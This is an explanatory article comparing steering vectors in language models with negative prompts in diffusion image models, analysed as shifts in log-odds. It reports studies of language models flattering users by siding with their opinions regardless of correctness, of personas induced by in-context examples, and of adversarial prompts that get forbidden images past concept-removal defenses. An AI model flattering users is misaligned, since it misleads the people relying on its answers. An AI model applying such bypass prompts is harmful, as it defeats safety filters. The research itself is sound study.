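# Do inference-time steering methods fail in the same ways in language models and image models?

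## How steering vectors and negative prompts subtract

Inference-time steering changes what a generative AI model produces while it runs, without retraining it or altering its weights, the numbers set during training. Two common forms work by subtraction. In language models, developers subtract a steering vector, a direction that represents some behavior, from the numbers the model computes internally. In diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, users write a negative prompt describing what the image should not contain, and the software moves each step away from it. The two operations look similar on paper, but it is less clear whether they fail in the same ways. The cases that matter most are those where an unsteered model produces the unwanted thing nearly every time.

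Researchers often steer language models toward or away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) gave the chatbot Llama 2 7B a message from a user who thought people should eat only dessert at every meal. When they added a sycophancy vector, the model called this a great idea. When they subtracted the same vector, it declined to recommend the diet and brought up sugar, calories and fat.

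Koh, Hong and colleagues (2025) found in *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content* that the image model Stable Diffusion almost always draws Charlie Chaplin with a mustache, even when explicitly told to leave it out. Several earlier suppression methods also failed to remove the mustache, including one that acts on the model's noise predictions. Koh and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, meaning that the mustache is bound to Chaplin's name.

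### Steering vectors in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model starts with a list of numbers representing each token in the text so far. Each layer computes updates from these lists and adds them to the lists. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe the running sum of each token's initial list and these updates as the "residual stream". Its value at one layer and one position is an activation. In GPT-2-XL, an early model that they steered, each activation has 1,600 numbers.

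A list of 1,600 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and the difference between two such points gives a direction. Steering relies on the empirical finding that some behaviors line up with directions in this space. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cite evidence of this for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment. They also find that steering becomes unreliable when a behavior has no coherent direction.

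To find the direction for sycophancy, Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with one sycophantic answer and one honest answer. They ran each question through the model twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the letter of the honest one, and recorded the activation at that letter. Then they averaged the differences:

v = mean activation with the behavior − mean activation without it

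The two texts in a pair differ by a single letter, so subtracting their activations cancels most of what the question contributes. Averaging the differences over hundreds of pairs removes much of the remaining noise and gives the steering vector v.

Using it takes one line of arithmetic. While the model writes its answer, the developer replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h − αv

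and the remaining layers carry on from h′ as usual. The number α sets how hard to push. Most papers write the formula with a plus sign and suppress a behavior by choosing a negative steering strength, as *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) does. A steering strength of −2 is the same thing as α = 2. Implementations also differ over where to apply the change. Panickssery and colleagues steer at every position after the user's prompt, while others steer the prompt as well.

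A second kind of subtractive steering removes only the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, and the product h · v̂ measures how far h extends in that direction. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first tracking sycophancy and the second tracking the topic, so that v = (1, 0), and let α = 2. An activation of (3, 1) becomes (1, 1) under plain subtraction and (0, 1) under removal. An activation of (0.5, 1) becomes (−1.5, 1) under plain subtraction and again (0, 1) under removal. Plain subtraction moves every activation by the same amount, so it can undershoot on a very sycophantic input and overshoot on a mild one. Removal adapts the shift to the input, but it always sets the component along v to zero, which can be too low. If honest answers average 2 along v and sycophantic ones average 4, removal pushes both below the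 honest average. Braun and colleagues studied only the constant shift, and they doubt that their findings carry over to methods built on projections.

In tests, subtracting a sycophancy vector has reduced sycophancy moderately. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Gemma 2 27B sided with the user 59.7% of the time, and subtracting the vector lowered that by 8.9 percentage points. Qwen 3 32B fell by 20.9 points, from 84% to roughly 63%, which is well above the 50% expected from random choice. Some of Qwen's drop may be unrelated to sycophancy, because random vectors of the same size lowered its rate by 5.3 points on average.

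The effect was smaller in the original multiple-choice tests. In Llama 2 13B, subtracting the vector cut the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56 over 50 questions. Adding the vector should have raised the probability, but it fell to 0.60.

The idea was used in image generation before it was used in text. Turner and colleagues trace it to work from 2016 in which researchers shifted an image generator's activations along a direction for smiles. Steering vectors for language models appeared by 2022, but each one had to be found by numerical optimization. In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which doesn't need that step. It takes a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it runs. A vector for weddings, added at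 the best layer, put wedding-related words into more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's outputs, against about 2% without it. Panickssery and colleagues judged a single pair too noisy to work consistently across behaviors, so they used a dataset of pairs instead. Their method, contrastive activation addition, has since become a standard baseline.

Both methods belong to a wider practice that researchers call representation engineering or activation engineering, which includes locating concepts such as honesty or emotion in a model's activations as well as changing them. Andy Zou and colleagues used the name "representation engineering" in 2023 for a set of such techniques.

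### Negative prompts in image models

Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to an image and having the network predict that noise from the noisy image, its caption and the noise level. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to predict the noise and removes part of it. This typically takes a few dozen steps in research. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

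Nearly every text-to-image model of this kind has relied on classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced as a way to trade variety for fidelity. An earlier technique had pushed images toward a category with the help of a separate classifier, which someone first had to train on noisy images. Ho and Salimans got rid of the classifier by deleting the condition (for a text-to-image model, the caption) at random during training. One network then learns to predict noise both with a caption and without one. At each step of generation, the software runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

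guided prediction = empty-prompt prediction + s × (prompt prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

Here s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it overshoots that prediction in the direction of the prompt. Ho and Salimans wrote the strength as w, where s = 1 + w.

A negative prompt changes one term. The software runs the network on the user's list of unwanted things instead of on an empty text:

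guided prediction = negative prediction + s × (prompt prediction − negative prediction)

*PP-CFG* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for Qwen-Image and Wan2.1, recent models for images and video. Multiplied out, it is s × prompt prediction − (s − 1) × negative prediction, where s is the guidance scale. At a scale of 7, the sampler multiplies the prompt prediction by 7 and subtracts 6 times the negative prediction. At a scale of 1, the negative prompt has no effect.

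Another version uses three predictions. It starts from the empty-prompt prediction and adds s × (prompt prediction − negative prediction). In *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling*, Desai and Vasconcelos (2024) consider this version better grounded in theory. But it runs the network three times per step, and practitioners get similar results from the two-run rule at a slightly different scale, so the two-run rule became the default.

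One step of the Chaplin portrait, shrunk to two pixels, shows the rule at work. One pixel lies on the upper lip and the other on the bowler hat, and a positive noise prediction means that the pixel is too bright and should get darker. The numbers are invented, with s = 3:

| | Lip pixel | Hat pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for "Charlie Chaplin" | 2 | 2 |
| Prediction for the empty prompt | 1 | 1 |
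| Prediction for "mustache" | 3 | 1 |
| Guided, no negative prompt | 1 + 3 × (2 − 1) = 4 | 1 + 3 × (2 − 1) = 4 |
| Guided, negative prompt "mustache" | 3 + 3 × (2 − 3) = 0 | 1 + 3 × (2 − 1) = 4 |

Without a negative prompt, the sampler darkens both the hat pixel and the lip pixel, so Chaplin has a hat and a mustache. With the negative prompt, it darkens the hat just as much but doesn't darken the lip. This removes the mustache because the network predicts more darkness on the lip for "mustache" than for "Charlie Chaplin". At a scale of 7, the lip value would be −4, so the sampler would lighten the lip, and the hat value would double to 8.

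Negative prompts have both an academic and an amateur origin. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) defined a NOT operator for diffusion models, which divides the probability of an image by its probability under the unwanted concept. The version that spread came from the hobbyist developer of AUTOMATIC1111, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion. According to the project's wiki page on negative prompts, cited here in its Chinese translation *否定提示*, the sampling code already took an empty text as an input, and the feature replaces it with the user's text. The developer believed he was the first to do this. Users adopted the feature because it cleaned up common deformities such as extra limbs.

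### Why "without" does not do the same job

A negative prompt for the Chaplin portrait contains the word "mustache" and no word of negation, because the formula already subtracts the prediction made from the negative prompt. If the ordinary prompt says "without a mustache" instead, the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, passes "mustache" to the network as part of the description, and the sampler never subtracts a prediction for it.

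Image models often draw an object that the prompt tells them to leave out. Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion from the prompt "a man without glasses", and their detection score for glasses was 0.819. For "a face without glasses" it was only 0.122. They think the gap comes partly from training data in which many photographs of men include glasses that the captions don't mention. Blanking only the encoded word "glasses", or only the padding symbols that fill up the rest of the prompt, did not remove the glasses. Blanking both did, so the encoder had copied information about glasses into the padding. According to *VSF* (2025), the prompt "a scientist who is not wearing glasses" sometimes even yields glasses more often than "a scientist" does.

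Newer image models still handle negation poorly. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) evaluated more than 900,000 images for prompts such as "a desk without a lamp". On its measure of sensitivity to negation, every open model scored below 0.038, and GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image reached only about 0.09. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tested eleven models on negated attributes and relations as well as objects. In 41.5% of the statements that the models failed, the image showed what the prompt ruled out. Replacing the text encoder in the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one built to handle negation raised accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

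In language models, the counterpart to a negative prompt is a written instruction, such as one not to flatter. Panickssery and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B this instruction in a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation. It lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. Subtracting the steering vector instead lowered it to 0.56, and doing both lowered it to 0.55.

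### Where the two operations differ

Both formulas have a minus sign and a multiplier, but the quantities they subtract behave differently. A steering vector is fixed. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), for example, computed one sycophancy vector per model from 100 questions, froze it, and applied it at every token the model generated. The five-hundredth token gets the same adjustment as the first, even if the conversation has changed topic.

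A negative prompt subtracts a vector whose size and direction change from step to step, even though the prompt's text stays constant. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, stress that at every step the network makes its two predictions separately, from the same noisy image, and that they are combined only by subtraction. The difference between them therefore depends on what the half-finished image already contains. Before a face has formed, the prediction for "glasses" has little to act on. Once the sampler has removed the glasses, the next prediction starts from an image without them.

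Steering vectors and negative prompts also subtract at different points in the computation. Kelkar and colleagues steered Gemma at layer 22 of 46, so about half of the network then processed the altered activation, and later layers can amplify or dampen the change. A negative prompt acts on the network's finished output, so only the sampler's arithmetic is applied between the subtraction and the image. The altered image then goes back into the network for the next step. Similarly, each steered token becomes part of the text that a language model reads next.

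A developer using a steering vector can raise α without changing anything else in the formula. In the standard negative-prompt rule, however, the weights on the two predictions are s and −(s − 1), which always add up to 1, so pushing harder away from the mustache also pushes harder toward everything else in the prompt. That is why the hat in the two-pixel example went from 4 to 8 when the scale rose.

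None of these differences is inherent to language models or image models. Koh and colleagues suppress the mustache by subtracting a vector from the encoded name "Charlie Chaplin", which is closer in form to steering than to a negative prompt, and other researchers have put steering vectors directly inside image models. Faster image models are another reason to subtract inside the network. Many are distilled, meaning they are trained to reproduce in a few steps what a slower model does in dozens, and they typically make a single prediction per step, with no negative prediction to subtract. He and colleagues restore negative prompts to such models by subtracting the response to the negative prompt from the response to the main prompt in the attention layers, which connect words to regions of the image. On their test of 1,000 cases, the fast models removed the named object more often than the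 slower models they came from.

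## Subtraction as a change in the odds of a concept

Steering vectors and negative prompts subtract different quantities at different points in the computation, but the mathematics of both comes down to changing the odds of an unwanted concept. This is the best theoretical reason to expect them to fail alike. If a behavior has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% gives log-odds of 0, 98% gives about 4 and 99.97% gives about 8. The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability:

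p = σ(log-odds) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

As a probability approaches 100%, its log-odds grow without limit. Two behaviors that a model shows almost every time can therefore have very different log-odds, and a subtraction that suppresses one may barely affect the other.

### Steering as a shift in log-odds

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies steering together with in-context learning, in which a language model learns a pattern from examples in its prompt. For example, a chat model becomes likely to give psychopathic answers when its prompt contains dozens of exchanges in which an assistant gives them. In the paper's theory, steering and examples both change the probability that the model assigns to a concept, such as a persona, as opposed to its absence.

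The steering part rests on one assumption, that the concept's log-odds are a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation h:

log-odds = w · h + constant

Adding m times the steering vector v changes this to

w · (h + mv) + constant = (w · h + constant) + m(w · v)

The last term doesn't contain h, so steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount, a·m, for every input, where a = w · v. A negative m suppresses the concept. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the model's prior, which is the probability it assigns to the concept before any evidence.

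Examples supply the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues assume that each example that fits the persona counts against the persona's absence. If all examples counted equally, N of them would add an amount proportional to N. But earlier work had found that later examples add less than earlier ones, following a power law. If the nth example adds an amount proportional to n^(−α), the total grows roughly as N^(1−α). Together, the pieces give

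log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, and γ sets how much the examples count. The α here is the rate at which examples lose force, and is unrelated to the α that multiplied the steering vector in the previous section. (Several of the paper's intermediate equations have a minus sign inside σ, which would reverse the predictions. Its final formula is the one given here.)

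Suppose that a = 1.5 and that a developer steers with m = −3, so that every log-odds falls by 4.5. For three inputs without examples, these invented numbers give:

| Log-odds before | Probability before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | −6.5 | 0.15% |
| 4 | 98% | −0.5 | 38% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.5 | 97% |

The subtraction divides the odds by about 90 in every row. That is more than enough to suppress the behavior for the first input, and it brings the second below half, but the third still shows the behavior 97% of the time. Before steering, a tester who sampled a hundred answers to each of the last two inputs could hardly have told them apart. Reducing the third input's rate to 38% would take an m of about −5.7.

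The formula also predicts how many examples it takes to undo a subtraction. For a persona that the model normally avoids, with b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds reach zero at 16 examples without steering and at about 72 with m = −3. The attack needs more examples after the subtraction, but it is still possible, and near the threshold a few more examples can flip the model's behavior.

To test the theory, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, and measured the probability of the yes or no answer that matched a persona. They used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each set of 1,000 statements, the matching answer was "yes" for half and "no" for the rest, so a general drift toward "yes" could not produce the effect. They tested 29 steering strengths with each of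 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, and averaged the model's answers over 100 random sequences of examples for each count. Then they fitted a, b, γ and α to part of this grid and predicted the probabilities at the steering strengths they had held out. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98. The formula also predicted where the answer matching the persona would become the more likely one (r = 0.97).

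The results were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, with correlations of 0.97 or 0.98 over the whole grid. The correlation was 0.96 on a task with three possible answers, in which the model had to learn scrambled sentiment labels for financial news. The fit was weakest, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science. Of the behaviors tested, these traits are the closest to a strongly encoded behavior. The model could still be steered on them, and its response had roughly the predicted shape.

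A correlation of 0.98 still leaves the formula largely untested at the extremes, because it is calculated from probabilities. A change from 99.97% to 97% hardly affects the correlation, although it is a change of 4.5 units in log-odds. The derivation also requires every prompt to shift by the same amount, which a fit to averages over many prompts doesn't show. And the theory allows only two outcomes, the concept or its absence, whereas a model that stops being sycophantic could become honest, evasive or hostile.

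### Negative prompts as division by a density

For diffusion models, the counterpart of this theory concerns the probability density of images, which describes how likely the model is to produce a given image x for a given prompt. The model's noise prediction equals the slope of the logarithm of the density of noisy images, multiplied by a negative factor that depends only on the noise level. Removing the predicted noise therefore moves the image toward more probable images.

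Logarithms turn powers into multiples and division into subtraction. Because the standard rule computes s × prompt prediction − (s − 1) × negative prediction, where s is the guidance scale, it follows the slope of the logarithm of

density(x | prompt)^s / density(x | negative prompt)^(s−1)

So the rule raises the prompt's density to the power s and divides it by the negative prompt's density to the power s − 1. An image gets a high density if it fits the prompt much better than it fits the negative prompt.

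The resemblance to steering is clearest in an imaginary world with only two images, one of a face with a mustache and one without. The formula then reduces to a statement about the log-odds of the mustache:

guided log-odds = prompt log-odds − (s − 1) × (negative-prompt log-odds − prompt log-odds)

This rule also subtracts from the log-odds, but the amount depends on the prompt. Suppose s = 3 and the log-odds of a mustache are 6 under the negative prompt "mustache". If they are 4 under the prompt "Charlie Chaplin", the rule subtracts 2 × (6 − 4) = 4, and the probability of a mustache falls from 98% to 50%. If they are 5.5 under that prompt, the rule subtracts only 1, and 99% of the portraits still have a mustache. For "a newborn baby", with log-odds of −6, the rule subtracts 24, even though almost no baby would have had a mustache anyway.

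In this simplified setting, a negative prompt handles strongly encoded content worse than a steering vector does. Steering lowers every log-odds by the same amount, while a negative prompt lowers it less the more strongly the prompt itself implies the unwanted content. In the extreme case, the two predictions become nearly equal, causing guidance collapse.

The baby shows the opposite problem. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) analyze it in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* for a simpler rule without a main prompt. That rule starts from the model's ordinary prediction and pushes away from a concept with a constant weight λ. This corresponds to dividing the density of each image by p^λ, where p is the probability that the image shows the concept. As p approaches zero, the quotient grows without limit, so the formula may not define a proper probability distribution. Chang,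 Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *ContrastiveCFG* that this pushes the sampler toward images as unlike the concept as possible, which can carry it outside the range of realistic images.

Koulischer and colleagues demonstrated the failure on one-dimensional data with several peaks, where they could compute every quantity exactly. When they tried to avoid one peak and keep the others, the constant weight failed to reproduce the others. They caution that the failure may not be as severe for real images, and negative prompts often work in practice.

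### What exact exclusion requires

Suppose that the goal is to remove every image showing a concept and leave the relative frequencies of all others unchanged. The target density is then

density(x) × (1 − p)

where p is again the probability that x shows the concept. To follow this density, the sampler needs the slope of its logarithm. The first factor contributes the ordinary prediction. For the second, the chain rule gives

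slope of log(1 − p) = −[p / (1 − p)] × slope of log p

By Bayes' rule, p is proportional to density(x | concept) / density(x). The slope of log p is therefore the slope of the first log-density minus the slope of the second, which the two noise predictions already supply. In terms of predictions, the result is

guided prediction = ordinary prediction − [p / (1 − p)] × (concept prediction − ordinary prediction)

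The standard negative-prompt rule has the same form, with the prompt prediction as the ordinary one and the constant s − 1 in place of p / (1 − p). The correct weight is thus the current odds of the concept. It is 49 at p = 0.98 and 0.02 at p = 0.02. A guidance scale of 7 fixes the weight at 6, which is right only when p is about 86%. (Strictly, the concept prediction should be for images that fit the prompt and also show the concept. A negative prompt usually describes the concept alone.)

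The weight has to vary this much because the difference between the two predictions shrinks as the concept becomes certain. Once an image unmistakably shows a mustache, small changes to it hardly affect p, so log p is nearly flat. Measured against the slope of the concept's log-odds, the difference between the predictions is 1 − p. A constant weight of 1 therefore gives a push of 1 − p, while exact exclusion requires p:

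| Probability of the concept (p) | Correct weight, p / (1 − p) | Push with a constant weight of 1 | Push required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

A constant weight pushes hardest where the concept is absent and most weakly where it is almost certain, which is the reverse of the pattern needed. Steering falls between the two patterns, since in Bigelow and colleagues' model it applies the same push everywhere. That push is still too weak for very likely behaviors and unnecessary for unlikely ones. Some steering methods therefore vary the strength with the input.

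Koulischer and colleagues built the correct weight into a method they call Dynamic Negative Guidance. Because p isn't known during sampling, the method estimates it as the image takes shape. It starts from a low guess, often 1%. At each step, the ordinary prediction and the concept prediction each give a point where the slightly cleaner image should land. The method raises p if the image lands closer to the concept prediction's point and lowers it otherwise. It then uses the new p to set the weight for the next step.

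A single step can lower p a lot but raise it only slightly, because a model trained only on cats predicts very badly when the image is a truck, while the general model predicts fairly well for both cats and trucks. To compensate, Koulischer and colleagues shrink each update to about a fifth of its size and add a small upward bias. They also keep p between fixed limits, since the weight becomes infinite at p = 1.

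Given the exact p in the one-dimensional test, the method recovered the remaining peaks. The next tests removed single classes from two standard sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR10. For all four classes tested in each set, the dynamic weight gave better image quality and a more even mix of the remaining classes than a constant weight did when few forbidden images remained. It also beat Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method that switches on only where the ordinary and unwanted predictions are close.

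For Stable Diffusion, they wrote five prompts that imply objects without naming them, such as a classic British breakfast. They gave each prompt a related negative prompt ("egg, sausage") and an unrelated one ("the view of a skyline"). Ideally, the related one changes the image and the unrelated one leaves it unchanged. Their score for this selectivity was higher with the dynamic weight than with the constant weight on all five prompts, with reported averages of 0.052 and 0.007. (The five scores listed for the constant weight average 0.012.) But they tuned the settings separately for each prompt, and the score doesn't measure whether the objects in the negative prompt disappeared.

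Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Concept Removal Guidance* while proposing a rival method. They measured the attack success rate of adversarial prompts, which attackers design to get forbidden images past a defense. FID here measures how far images for harmless prompts drift from the undefended model's, so lower is better.

| Model, unwanted content and prompt set | No defense | Constant weight | Dynamic weight |
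|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, violence, Ring-A-Bell (5-77) | 99% | 76% | 39% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, nudity, MMA-Diff | 95% | 45% | 14% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, nudity, Ring-A-Bell (77) | 90% | 17% | 20% |
| SDXL, nudity, P4D | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, nudity, P4D | 68% | 14% | 13% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID after nudity removal | – | 51.7 | 56.0 |
| SDXL, FID after nudity removal | – | 44.8 | 50.3 |
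| Stable Diffusion 3, FID after nudity removal | – | 35.8 | 34.1 |

The dynamic weight usually blocked more attacks than the constant weight, sometimes by a wide margin, as the theory predicts for content that the undefended model almost always produces. The theory also predicts that the dynamic weight drops to almost nothing on harmless prompts, so those images should have changed less, but on two of the three models they changed more. The same happened when Choi and colleagues suppressed Van Gogh's style and asked 30 people to identify the artist being imitated. Recognition of Van Gogh was 38% with the constant weight and 30% with the dynamic weight, but recognition of the artists who should have been unaffected also fell, from 82% to 72%.

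Choi and colleagues blame errors in the estimate of p. Near certainty, a small error changes the weight a lot, from 49 at p = 0.98 to 99 at p = 0.99. They also doubt that the target makes sense for free text. "Not a cat" is clear when an image must belong to one of ten classes, but "not violent" covers a vast set of images with no agreed boundary. In their analysis, p often stays at moderate values, which give the sampler only a weak signal.

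Chang and colleagues point out that exact exclusion can fail even with a perfect estimate. It keeps each image in proportion to 1 − p, so it removes the concept reliably only if p is close to 1 for every image that shows it. Many borderline images remain when wanted and unwanted categories overlap. Chang and colleagues instead propose ContrastiveCFG, which makes the weight depend on the distance between the two predictions. The weight is largest when the predictions agree and falls to zero as they separate, so the method leaves unrelated images unchanged.

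The test used 100 pairs of lookalike categories, such as malamutes and Siberian huskies, with one category requested and the other suppressed. A constant weight avoided the unwanted category in 99.96% of images, but only 50% showed the wanted one. Dynamic Negative Guidance produced the wanted category in 83% of images and avoided the other in 98.9%. For ContrastiveCFG, the figures were 91% and 99.3%. However, ContrastiveCFG's formula caps the weight, so the push is still close to zero when the two predictions nearly coincide. The method removes the needless push on unrelated images but doesn't supply the large weight that a near-certain concept requires.

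### Where the analogy stops

The standard rule is meant to sample from the density in the formula, but the images it produces follow a somewhat different distribution. Adding noise blurs a density, and the sampler combines the blurred densities at each noise level. To sample the combined density exactly, it would have to combine the original densities first and then blur the result. The order matters because, for example, if blurring is averaging two neighboring values, 1 and 3, and combining is squaring, then blurring first gives 4 and combining first gives 5. Exact exclusion at its basic strength avoids this problem if the sampler has the correct p for every noisy image, because conditioning on the concept's absence and adding noise can happen in either order, but Dynamic Negative Guidance only estimates p.

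Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, measured the resulting errors. They note that the usual methods, including Dynamic Negative Guidance, do not sample from any density one can write down, and that more computation doesn't remove the bias. Their test data had 12 clusters in three dimensions, and three of the clusters were unwanted. "Leak" is the average probability that a sample belongs to an unwanted cluster, and "distance" is how far the samples as a group are from the true target.

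| Method | Leak | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.253 | 3.6 |
| Constant weight, strength 0.5 | 0.068 | 9.7 |
| Constant weight, strength 1 | 0.018 | 20.5 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, strength 1 | 0.052 | 1.6 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, strength 2 | 0.015 | 3.5 |
| Takagi and Sugiyama's sampler | 0.012 | 1.8 |
| Sampler given the true target's slope | 0.012 | 1.5 |

The constant weight removed the unwanted clusters about as well as the stronger dynamic setting, but its samples were much farther from the target than unguided samples because they concentrated in a few of the permitted clusters. Takagi and Sugiyama come close to the ideal by generating many samples together, training a small classifier on them to estimate p, and repeatedly replacing samples likely to show the concept with copies of the others. They used this method with Stable Diffusion to avoid Van Gogh's style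 in paintings of a café terrace at night. When they generated 128 images at a time, their detector's average score for the style fell to 0.235, about the same as for a reference set chosen by filtering out the most Van Gogh-like images. With 64 at a time, it was 0.276.

Evidence also suggests that the density reading misses part of why guidance works. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) examined guidance in general, in which a sampler moves away from a weaker prediction. It found that guidance at the scales people use improves the finished images but makes the model's estimate of the clean image less accurate. Unguided estimates vary less than real data, and guidance restores the missing variation. Choosing the scale to match the variation in the data reproduced the hand-picked settings of eleven widely used models for images, video, audio, motion and world generation. A negative prompt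 may therefore improve a picture partly for reasons unrelated to the concept it names.

In language models, the analogy depends on steering strength. Bigelow and colleagues tested strengths from −10 to 10. In Llama-3.1-8B, the log-odds followed the straight line only between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two personas. Outside these ranges, the answers drifted toward 50%, even after many examples of the persona. The strength of −5.7 in the invented example would lie outside both ranges. Subtracting too much can therefore lower a behavior's score on a yes-or-no test from 98% to 50% because the model has started to answer at random. From the score alone, this would look like partial suppression.

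## What it means for a behavior to be strongly encoded

In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, how hard a behavior is to suppress depends on b, the behavior's log-odds before any steering, and a, the amount by which one unit of steering strength moves those log-odds. "Strongly encoded" could mean that b is high, so the model shows the behavior nearly every time, or that the model represents the behavior clearly, which should make a large. A high b makes subtraction harder, while a large a makes it easier. It is less confusing to reserve the phrase for behaviors the model shows often without steering, and to treat clarity of representation separately.

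### Four causes of a high unsteered rate

Some behaviors are defaults from training that appear even when nobody asks for them. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave two commercial image generators four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times each. More than 96% of the images showed white people. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image showed women more often and GPT Image 1.5 showed men more often, so the prompts alone can't explain the gender skew. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found a weaker default in 8,000 images of people in various occupations from four Stable Diffusion models, where 59% of the people looked white.

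Sycophancy is a similar default in language models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of their training. In one test, users described their beliefs and then asked which of two positions the model supported. After pretraining alone, before any chat training, the models sided with the user in 71–72% of answers. The finished models did so in 92–94%. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would score about 50%. Measuring a default requires this kind of baseline, along with many outputs from prompts that don't request the behavior.

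Users can also request the behavior in a prompt. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, told Llama 3.1 8B to play various roles and had GPT-4.1 grade the results. With only a prompt, its impersonations of public figures such as Marie Curie averaged 89 out of 100. Other prompts elicit a behavior less directly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how often a user's wrong opinion overturned a model's answer on a multiple-choice knowledge test. In all three models tested, this happened more often when the user gave the opinion over several rounds of conversation than in a single round.

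Image prompts can request something by accident. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) gives an example in which the main prompt described a banana and some cheese on a plate, and added that a pink elephant could not be seen anywhere. The negative prompt was "a pink elephant". SDXL included the elephant anyway, and Stable Diffusion 3 failed in the same way with a cake. These are selected failures, so they don't give a failure rate. To measure how much a prompt contributes, a researcher can delete the request and compare the log-odds with and without it.

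The unwanted feature may instead be tied to something the user wants, as the mustache is to Charlie Chaplin. In language models, flattery may be tied to deserved agreement in the same way. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A model trained on such data could learn flattery and deserved agreement together, although the data alone can't show that any model did.

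The first step in measuring binding is to compare how often the feature appears with and without the wanted concept. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Grok-2 Image drew no women among ten CEOs and only women among ten nurses. The second step is to test whether the feature can change while the concept stays. With a prompt written to counter stereotypes, all ten CEOs were women, so the link between CEOs and men was strong but easy to break. Chaplin's mustache usually appears even when the prompt explicitly excludes it, which suggests it is more tightly bound to him.

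Finally, fine-tuning can install a behavior, and running the same test before and after measures the change. Yang and colleagues also measured social sycophancy, the tendency to protect a user's self-image by validating feelings, avoiding direct advice and accepting doubtful premises. In SmolLM3 3B, it rose from 41% after pretraining to 77% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations. That is an increase of about 1.5 in log-odds. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained model received a different prompt format and only its coherent answers counted. Later training on human preferences, which researchers often blame for sycophancy, changed the score little.

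*DefaultShift* (2026) compared image models adapted to work in fewer steps with slower reference models. On 32 occupation prompts, a Turbo model amplified gender bias by 0.07 relative to its reference (95% interval 0.035 to 0.113). Two other fast models showed almost no change, and a fourth reduced the bias slightly, so speeding up a model sometimes changes its defaults. Fine-tuning an image model to reproduce a particular person or object can also teach the model unwanted details.

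These causes often combine. SmolLM3 was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, and a prompt could make it more sycophantic. Log-odds let a researcher estimate how much each cause adds to b.

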